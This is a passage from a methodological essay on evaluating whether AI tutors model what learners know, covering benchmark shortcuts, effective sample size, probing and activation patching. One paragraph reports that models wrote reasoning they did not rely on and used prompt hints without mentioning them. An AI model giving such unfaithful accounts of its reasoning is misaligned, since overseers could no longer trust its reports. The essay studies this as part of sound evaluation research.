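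A tester who looked only at Llama's unaided predictions might therefore miss an ability that it partly has. But as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge, a gain from a reminder doesn't prove that the model had a usable estimate all along. Sohail and colleagues found a gain that accurate predictions can't explain. In their inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. When the researchers made Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's move before choosing, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 cents, although its predictions were worse than guessing.

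Llama's 99.4% may also overstate its ability. The characters in SimpleToM are unaware of the problem, so a model that always answered "no, she doesn't know" would score 100% on awareness. The same bias let LLaMA2-70B pass its test. A matched set of stories in which the character does know, for instance because Mary has opened the can, would reveal this bias.

Worked examples had mixed effects. Showing Llama one answered behaviour question from a similar story raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its reasonableness score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to reason from what characters know, both scores should have risen. It may instead have taught a narrower rule, such as "choose the action of someone who suspects nothing".

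Some failures remained even when the researchers supplied the correct mental states. DynToM, another of the four sets, asks how characters' beliefs, feelings and intentions change over five scenes. Adding a table of the correct mental states for each scene to the prompt raised overall accuracy only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. Guessing would give about 14%. These models therefore had trouble both finding the information and using it.

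All three models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the size of the gap may be different in those. The same design can be used in Graph Teaching, where inference scaffolding already reminds the teacher of its own estimate of what the learner knows. A tester can compare the hints a teacher chooses unaided, after that reminder, and when told what the learner actually knows. An improvement after the reminder would suggest that the teacher can use an estimate but doesn't do so by default. The unaided result matters most to someone buying a tutor, unless the developer builds the reminder into the product.

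### Thirty runs of one teacher

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated runs of one model share a network and training history, so counting each run as a separate participant inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. Answers within a run also depend on each other, because earlier answers stay in the conversation.

At a temperature of zero, the problem is severe. Suppose a model completes 30 runs of 40 trials, which gives 1,200 scores on 20 graphs and their mirror images, and that any two scores on the same graph correlate at 0.9. A standard formula gives the number of independent scores that would carry as much information:

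$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{1200}{1 + 59 \times 0.9} \approx 22$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $m$ is the number per graph and $\rho$ is the correlation. The 1,200 scores give only as much information as about 22 independent scores, barely more than the number of graphs. Treating all 1,200 as independent would make the margin of error about seven times too small.

Raising the temperature does not make copies of an AI teacher into different teachers. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used language models to repeat 14 psychology studies. Low temperatures gave little or no variation in answers and exaggerated the effects, while high temperatures produced more unusable answers.

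The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. To say how well one model teaches on graphs of a certain kind, a tester should average its runs on each graph and treat the graphs as the sample. To compare two models or two prompts, the tester should take the difference on each graph, which removes the effect of some graphs being harder. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the language model. Lin suggests having at least 20 language models before relying on statistical methods that estimate the variation between them. Harootonian and colleagues had 12, seven of them from one company.

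Each simulated teacher in the study is one run of a model, so if the Bayes-Optimal Teacher fits all 30 runs of a model best, that is evidence of stable behaviour, not of 30 separate mentalizers. Different strategies fitted different runs of Llama-4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all at a temperature of zero. This variation may reflect the order of the graphs or near-ties between strategies more than any real difference between teachers.

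Sohail and colleagues treated 2,099 model runs as participants, alongside 251 people, and ran most of the models at a temperature of zero. Their runs vary more than those in Graph Teaching because the computer opponent's moves are partly random. Even so, asking GPT-4.1 to predict its opponent's move raised its average payoff by 6.3 standard deviations, whereas psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The effect is probably this large in large part because runs of the same model vary so little.

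### Lost answers and unequal settings

Before any analysis, a program has to find the hint in the model's reply. In the April 2026 study, the program took the last pair of single digits in brackets, so it would count a reply that ended "reveal (5,7), not (5,9)" as a choice of the useless edge. It would also miss any edge to a circle numbered 10 or higher, so a tester who builds larger graphs would have to change it. Testers who keep the full replies can check a sample by hand and correct such errors later.

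If the program found no valid edge, the researchers recorded the trial as missing and did not ask again. They don't report how often this happened. Missing answers can inflate a model's score if they come mostly from hard graphs. Suppose a teacher averages 0.95 on 30 trials and gives no usable answer on the other 10. Its score is 0.95 if the tester leaves out the missing trials and 0.71 if they count as zero. A tester should report both scores, along with how many answers were missing on each graph. The researchers also capped replies from the two Claude models, Llama and Qwen at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), so a model that reasoned at length could have run out of room before answering.

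Reasoning effort also differed between models. The appendix by Harootonian and colleagues lists high effort for o3-mini, low effort for o4-mini and the default for GPT-5 and o1-mini. A difference between o3-mini and o4-mini could therefore come from the setting rather than the model. Running each model at two or more settings would separate the two effects.

Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each possible answer, so they did not have to read its replies. This method loses no trials, but it may underrate a model such as GPT-oss, which normally reasons before it answers.

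Testers should also record each model's exact version and the test date. Lin cites a comparison in which GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between March and June 2023, although its name stayed the same. The April 2026 appendix gives dated versions for the Claude models but only general names, such as "gpt-4o", for OpenAI's.

### When to compare with people

A tester doesn't need human participants to find out whether a teacher has a learner model. In Graph Teaching, formulas determine the right hint, and a teacher passes if it consistently finds that hint on shortcut-proof items, regardless of how people score. Human results are necessary for claims about people, such as that a model teaches as well as they do or makes the same mistakes. They also help identify bad items. If most adults fail an item after showing that they understood the instructions, the item may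 be badly worded.

Many studies don't compare models and people on the same task. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that 17 of the studies it covered, or 34.7%, did so. Others reuse human results from earlier research. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Kosinski compared 11 models with results from earlier studies of children. Reusing results is especially risky when test items have been altered, because the changes may make the items harder for people too. If people get only 80% of the altered items right, a model that also gets 80% has not shown a weakness specific to machines.

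People and models may do the same task under different conditions. In Sohail and colleagues' games, the models could see the last ten rounds at every turn, while people had to remember them. People also had three or four seconds to choose, and the models had no time limit. GPT-5 beat people at rock-paper-scissors, but some of its lead may have come from being able to see past rounds. The researchers acknowledge that equal access to those rounds would have made the comparison stronger. They also used comprehension checks to help decide which models to test, so their results describe models that were likely to understand the games.

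In Graph Teaching, people see a picture while models read lists, and this difference could help either people or models. A tester could give some people the lists to measure how much the format matters. The human average is also a poor target, because it falls between a group that teaches well and one that uses heuristics. A model that matches the average may teach like very few actual people, so the tester should compare it with each group separately.

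## Vary the tracking load and look inside the model

A teacher's choices can't rule out every shortcut, but evidence about how it arrives at its hints can help. A tester can make the learner's knowledge harder to track and see whether the teaching gets worse. A tester with access to the model's internals can also look for a representation of that knowledge and alter it.

### More changes to track

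Keeping track of what someone knows takes more work each time that knowledge changes. A system that does this should make more mistakes as the changes add up, unless it has capacity to spare. Extra events that don't affect what the person knows should cause fewer mistakes. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, used this reasoning to test 28 language models released since May 2024.

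The models played a text game with two teams of two. In each scenario, players enter and leave a room and move objects between containers, and players outside can't see what happens inside. The game then announces which player will name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can tell a player what a container holds or ask a player about it, with a half-point penalty for either. It can also pass without a penalty. So telling a teammate something is worthwhile only if the teammate would otherwise be wrong. A tutor makes a similar decision about whether a student needs a hint.

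Each model saw 26 scenarios ten times, with different objects and containers. Ten people also played, mainly to confirm that the scenarios were clear. Ackerman reports that when models had to reply with only an action, those from before mid-2025 did no better than chance, while the best recent ones matched people at judging what others knew. None could reliably tell when its own information might be out of date. After leaving a room where other players remained, a model would typically pass when it should have asked its teammate what the container now held. When models could write out their reasoning first, the best were nearly perfect on every task.

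Some of the models' success at judging what others know may come from a shortcut. In one task, the teammate either is still in the room and knows the answer or has left and is now wrong, so the rule "tell your teammate if they have left" always works. In another task, the teammate has always left but may still be right, so the rule works only half the time. The table shows how often seven models chose correctly without writing out their reasoning.

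| Model | Teammate present and right, or absent and wrong | Teammate absent, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 53% |
| "Tell if they have left" | 100% | 50% |

Only GPT-5.2-chat clearly uses a better strategy than the rule. GPT-4o's score of 90% shows that Ackerman's summary of the older models is too sweeping, although the rule could explain that score.

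For the load test, Ackerman wrote new versions of the scenarios, some with extra events that didn't change what the players knew, and others with the same number of events as a comparison set but more changes in knowledge. For example, someone might move an object out of a container and back while the teammate is away, which makes the teammate's belief false and then true. Among the models that had succeeded at judging others without written reasoning, extra events had small and inconsistent effects, but extra changes in knowledge lowered accuracy. Ackerman takes this as a sign that these models were tracking what other players knew. Extra changes in knowledge had a similar effect on models that wrote out their reasoning, but extra events also lowered their accuracy.

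This is suggestive evidence, but a shortcut could produce the same drop. For example, the rule "tell your teammate if anything moved while they were away" is right after one move, wrong after a second move that puts the object back, and right again if the object then leaves for good. A system that tracks beliefs with limited capacity should get gradually worse with each move. A tester can distinguish the two by reporting accuracy separately for each number of moves. The comparison scenarios should also move the target object equally often, in case the model is losing track of the object rather than the belief. A system that shows no load effect might still be tracking beliefs, because it could store every change in a list and have no trouble with a long story.

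Two controls helped Ackerman locate the difficulty. Replacing the story with a list of what each player knew or believed raised the seven models' average from 64% to 97% on the task where the teammate is always absent, so they could choose the right action once they had this information. When Ackerman asked six of them directly what a mistaken teammate believed, they were right 99.7% of the time. They could report a belief but often didn't use it to choose an action, much like the models Saxena and colleagues tested.

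Written reasoning helped most when the right choice was to say nothing. In one scenario without it, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell its teammate that a bag held an orange, although the teammate had watched the orange go in. With written reasoning, the model took this into account and stayed silent. A tutor that made the first mistake would keep explaining things the student already knows.

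A load test would be easy to add to Graph Teaching. On the five-edge graph with E worth 7 points, the best hint for a learner that went S→A→C is A→D. If someone else tells the learner about A→D first, the best hint becomes S→B or B→E. If the learner then forgets A→D, the best hint is A→D again. As a control, the same messages can be about a different learner, which adds the same amount of text but shouldn't change the hint.

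### Less room to reason

Harootonian and colleagues suggest a related test that nobody appears to have run. If language models are less likely to use more demanding strategies, as people seem to be, then limiting a model's time, context or number of tokens should push it towards simpler teaching rules.

The five-edge graph can make this prediction precise. If a tight budget makes a teacher give up inverse planning, the value of E at which it stops choosing A→D should fall from 9 to 6, or to 3 if the teacher falls back on reward alone. If the budget only makes its choices noisier, A→D and B→E should still be equally common when E is 9. The tester should count unfinished replies separately, because a model that runs out of tokens hasn't switched to a simpler rule.

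Qwen3-Next 80B would be a good model to start with because it appears in both studies. In Ackerman's game, it was among the weakest models when it could write only its action, and it got 38% right on the task that the "tell if they have left" rule solves perfectly. In Graph Teaching, where it could explain itself before answering, it was not one of the four models with clearly mixed strategies. The tasks are too different to attribute this to the explanations, but running the model on Graph Teaching with and without them would take little work.

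More reasoning doesn't always improve social judgements. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models became less accurate at higher effort settings on questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Bob thinks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model did best with 2,000. Lowering the limit could therefore improve a teacher's hints, at least until the limit becomes very low.

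Effort settings may also work differently from human effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) measured a model's effort by the length of its reasoning on tasks such as arithmetic and syllogisms. Changing the setting did not change how well reasoning length matched the effort people needed. A teacher that keeps its strategy at every setting may still be sensitive to some other demand.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) varies the reasoning budget and records how models interpret words such as "some" at each level, as well as whether they get more answers right. A teaching test could likewise record which strategy best fits the AI teacher's behavior at each budget, because the Teaching Score alone can't show whether the teacher is using a simpler rule or making careless errors.

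Reading the teacher's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for looking inside the model, because models can write reasoning that they don't rely on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models based their answers on a hint in the prompt but didn't mention it, and others in which they went on reasoning long after settling on an answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats written reasoning as an account of the model's computation that can omit or distort what mattered. In Graph Teaching, a teacher might write "the learner would have gone to D if it had known the way", which looks like inverse planning. However, the instructions for inference scaffolding contain very similar sentences, so the teacher could be repeating them to justify a hint that it chose by local repair.

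Written reasoning is better evidence when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. One such task is judging whether the model's own information is out of date, which every model in Ackerman's study failed to do without written reasoning. A tester can also edit the reasoning, such as by changing "the learner doesn't know A→D" to "the learner knows A→D", and let the model continue. If the model still reveals A→D, the sentence probably had little effect on the hint.

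### Reading a signal and changing it

A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Components called *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. The numbers produced along the way are the model's *activations*.

*Probing* tests what information the activations contain. A researcher records the activations for many prompts and trains a simple classifier to predict a fact from them, such as whether the learner knows a certain edge. If the classifier also works on new prompts, the activations contain that information in some form.

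*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) probed six small language models for 23 misconceptions behind wrong answers to school maths questions, such as using the same operation instead of its inverse when solving an equation. The probes identified the right misconception 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common one. But they did almost as well, at 40% to 45%, when the model had read the question but not the wrong answer. The probes therefore mostly detected which mistakes a question tends to cause, not what a particular student misunderstood. A tutor could have that information and still give every student the same explanation.

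A probe for a learner model would have to detect something that varies from learner to learner on the same problem. One option is to use the activations to predict the Bayes-Optimal Teacher's estimates, such as the chance that the learner lacks each edge. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) similarly used linear regression to compare a model's activations with an ideal observer's beliefs about a hidden feature of a text. It also probed control models that had not learned how the hidden feature changed over time. Controls matter when probing a teacher too, because the probe itself might work out the estimates from the route and point values. Running the probe on a model with random weights would help reveal this.

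A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses it by running the model on two prompts, copying some activations from one run into the other and checking whether the answer changes. In Graph Teaching, one prompt could describe a learner that went S→A→C and the other a learner that went S→A→D. If copying the output of one attention head changes the hint, that head carries information that affects the hint. Testing every component requires a separate run for each, so researchers often use a faster approximation to find promising ones, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. They then check these with real patches.

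Patching can also reveal intermediate steps. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks. In one example, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. They copied in activations from another story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink. Copying from late layers changed the answer to "tea", but copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story. The activations in those layers evidently encoded where to find the answer, which the model had not yet retrieved.

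In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues used patching to examine how Qwen2.5-14B handles false beliefs. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In a matched story, she sees him move it. A second set of pairs replaced Alice with a photograph taken before or after the move. A third used Python code in which a variable either keeps a copy of an old list or changes when the list does. In all three sets, the model has to work out whether a representation still matches the world.

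The researchers patched each of the model's 1,920 attention heads in turn, using pairs of prompts that differed in whether Alice's belief was out of date, in the right answer, or in both. The heads that signalled whether her belief was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The sum of the effects from the first two kinds of pair had a correlation of 0.98 with the effects from pairs that differed in both.

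Mostly the same heads signalled that a photograph or a Python variable was out of date. Across all the heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.90 with those for code, and the effects for photographs and code correlated at 0.85. The signals were also partly interchangeable. Adding the signal from outdated photographs pushed the model towards Alice's old location slightly more strongly than adding the signal from belief stories did. Other substitutions had weaker effects, and the signal from code had only 23% of the normal effect on questions about photographs.

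### Does the mechanism have to be specific to minds?

Sahin and colleagues conclude that Qwen solves these tasks with general-purpose parts, but they don't rule out other circuits that deal only with beliefs. Whether general-purpose parts can amount to mentalizing depends on how the word is defined. In the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence of machinery specialized for thinking about minds. By that standard, Qwen's mechanism doesn't resemble human mentalizing.

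It could still support a learner model even if it also serves other purposes, just as people use general-purpose memory when they think about others. A bigger concern is that the signal Sahin and colleagues found may indicate only that something is out of date, while a teacher also needs to know who is missing what. The experiments always had two possible answers and one relevant belief, so they can't show whether the model keeps one person's belief separate from another's.

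Treating a learner like a photograph would also fail when the learner can draw conclusions. If Alice knows that the truck always moves to Juniper Lane at noon, she will look for it there in the afternoon, even though she never saw it move. A photograph taken that morning will still show the truck on Elm Avenue. A tester could pair questions about a person with questions about a photograph to test whether a model's general mechanism accounts for how minds differ from records.

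Brain imaging gives some evidence that human teachers represent what their learners believe. Vélez, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, scanned 28 people while they chose examples to teach others how to answer abstract multiple-choice questions. The teachers' choices best fit a model that picks the examples most likely to make the learner believe the right answer. Activity in the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, and in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, tracked how strongly the learner should believe that answer. The teachers' predictions of how well learners would do closely matched the results of 140 other people who learned from the same examples.

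This evidence is closer to probing than to patching. It shows that brain activity varies with the learner's expected beliefs, in regions that other research links to mentalizing, but the researchers didn't alter that activity to see whether the teaching changed. Studies that record teachers and learners together are harder to interpret because their results differ, and even consistent synchrony wouldn't show what the teacher was representing. *Learning with others* found that people learned more when activity over the temporoparietal junction was more synchronized between teacher and learner, while *The impact of teachers’ autonomy support on students’ academic performance* found no such synchrony on the right side.

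### What a model learns from a few examples

The *inductive bias probe* looks for an underlying representation without examining activations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, start from the idea that what a system already understands affects how it generalizes from a little new data. They choose a possible underlying state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and create many small datasets whose labels depend only on that state. They fine-tune the model separately on each dataset, which means training it a little further, and compare its predictions $\hat{m}$ for new inputs $x$ and $x'$:

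$$\text{R-IB} = P\bigl(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \text{same state}\bigr), \qquad \text{D-IB} = P\bigl(\hat{m}(x) \neq \hat{m}(x') \mid \text{different states}\bigr)$$

A model that generalizes by the state should give the same label to inputs that share a state, which makes R-IB high. It should often give different labels to inputs with different states, which makes D-IB high. Both measures are necessary because a model that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB.

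In their best-known experiment, the researchers trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance between them. The force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were nonsensical. The formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and it never matched Newton's law. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

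Models trained on records of Othello games nearly always chose legal moves, but they tended to treat different board positions as alike if the same moves were legal in both. An AI teacher could likewise learn to group learners by the hint they need without representing what each learner knows.

The five-edge graph can separate these possibilities. If the learner went S→A→C, raising E from 7 to 12 points changes the best hint but not what the route reveals about the learner's knowledge. If B and E are both worth nothing, the best hint is A→D, the same as when E is worth 7, but the route reveals nothing about the learner's knowledge of S→B or B→E. A tester could build many graphs of each kind and fine-tune the teacher on arbitrary labels that depend only on what the route reveals. A teacher with a learner model should tend to group the graphs where E is worth 7 with those where E is worth 12.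 A teacher that has learned only which hint to give should group the graphs where E is worth 7 with those where B and E are worth nothing.

A model that does badly on such a test may still have a useful representation. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbital failure to the original model's division of space into thousands of separate bins, which made it hard to learn which positions were close together. They trained new models on continuous coordinates with some added noise. A probe found an almost perfect representation of the force when a model received only the last two positions. With 100 positions, the probe instead found the shape of the elliptical orbit, and the model's long-range predictions were better.

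The models with the longer context had a sensible representation, but not the one in Newton's laws. A teacher might similarly represent a learner's general skill or typical mistakes instead of a list of known edges, so a tester should probe for more than one possible state. Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes, so it is unclear whether their models would pass the inductive bias probe.

### The decisive experiment for teaching

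The most direct test of a learner model would be to find the teacher's internal signal for "this learner lacks this edge", change it and see whether the hint changes as the Bayes-Optimal Teacher predicts. To find the signal, a tester could compare activations on prompts that differ only in what they say the learner knows, then confirm that the same signal appears when the teacher has to infer the learner's knowledge from a route.

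The prediction must distinguish a signal about what the learner knows from one that only means "reveal this edge". The table shows how it does this for a learner that took the path S→A→C on the five-edge graph, where E is worth 7 points.

| Change to the signal | Hint if it represents the learner's knowledge | Hint if it means "reveal this edge" |
|---|---|---|
| None | A→D | A→D |
| Learner knows A→D | S→B or B→E | Something other than A→D |
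| Learner certainly lacks S→B | S→B | S→B |
| Learner knows S→B | B→E | A→D |
| Learner knows B→E | S→B | A→D |

The last two rows are the most informative, because changing the signal for one edge should lead the teacher to reveal a different one. A learner that knows S→B and still went to A cannot know B→E, so revealing B→E will certainly gain it 7 points. If the signal only marked the edge to reveal, the teacher would still give its original hint after S→B was made to look known.

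The same change should also affect other uses of the learner model. If the signal now indicates that the learner knows A→D, the teacher should predict that the learner will go to D on its next trip. Random changes of the same size should not have these effects, and the teacher should still be able to read the graph and add up points. An amortized teacher could also pass if it forms an estimate of what the learner knows.

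A failure would be harder to interpret. The teacher might store the information in several places, so that changing one copy has little effect, or the tester might have found a signal that only correlates with the one the teacher uses.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of December 2026. Kavuri et al. probed for student misconceptions but left causal tests to future work. Sahin et al. and Prakash et al. changed internal signals, but their models answered questions about stories and did not have to choose what to teach. *CoSToM* (2026) copies activations from a model that has read a dialogue into a second copy of the model, then asks the copy about a speaker's beliefs, desires or intentions. This can show that the activations contain such information, but not that the original model uses it to decide what to say.

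The experiment requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually give to outsiders. Of the twelve models that Harootonian and colleagues tested, only Llama-4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next 80B have public weights. Qwen3-Next is the better candidate because different strategies fitted different runs of Llama-4 Maverick.
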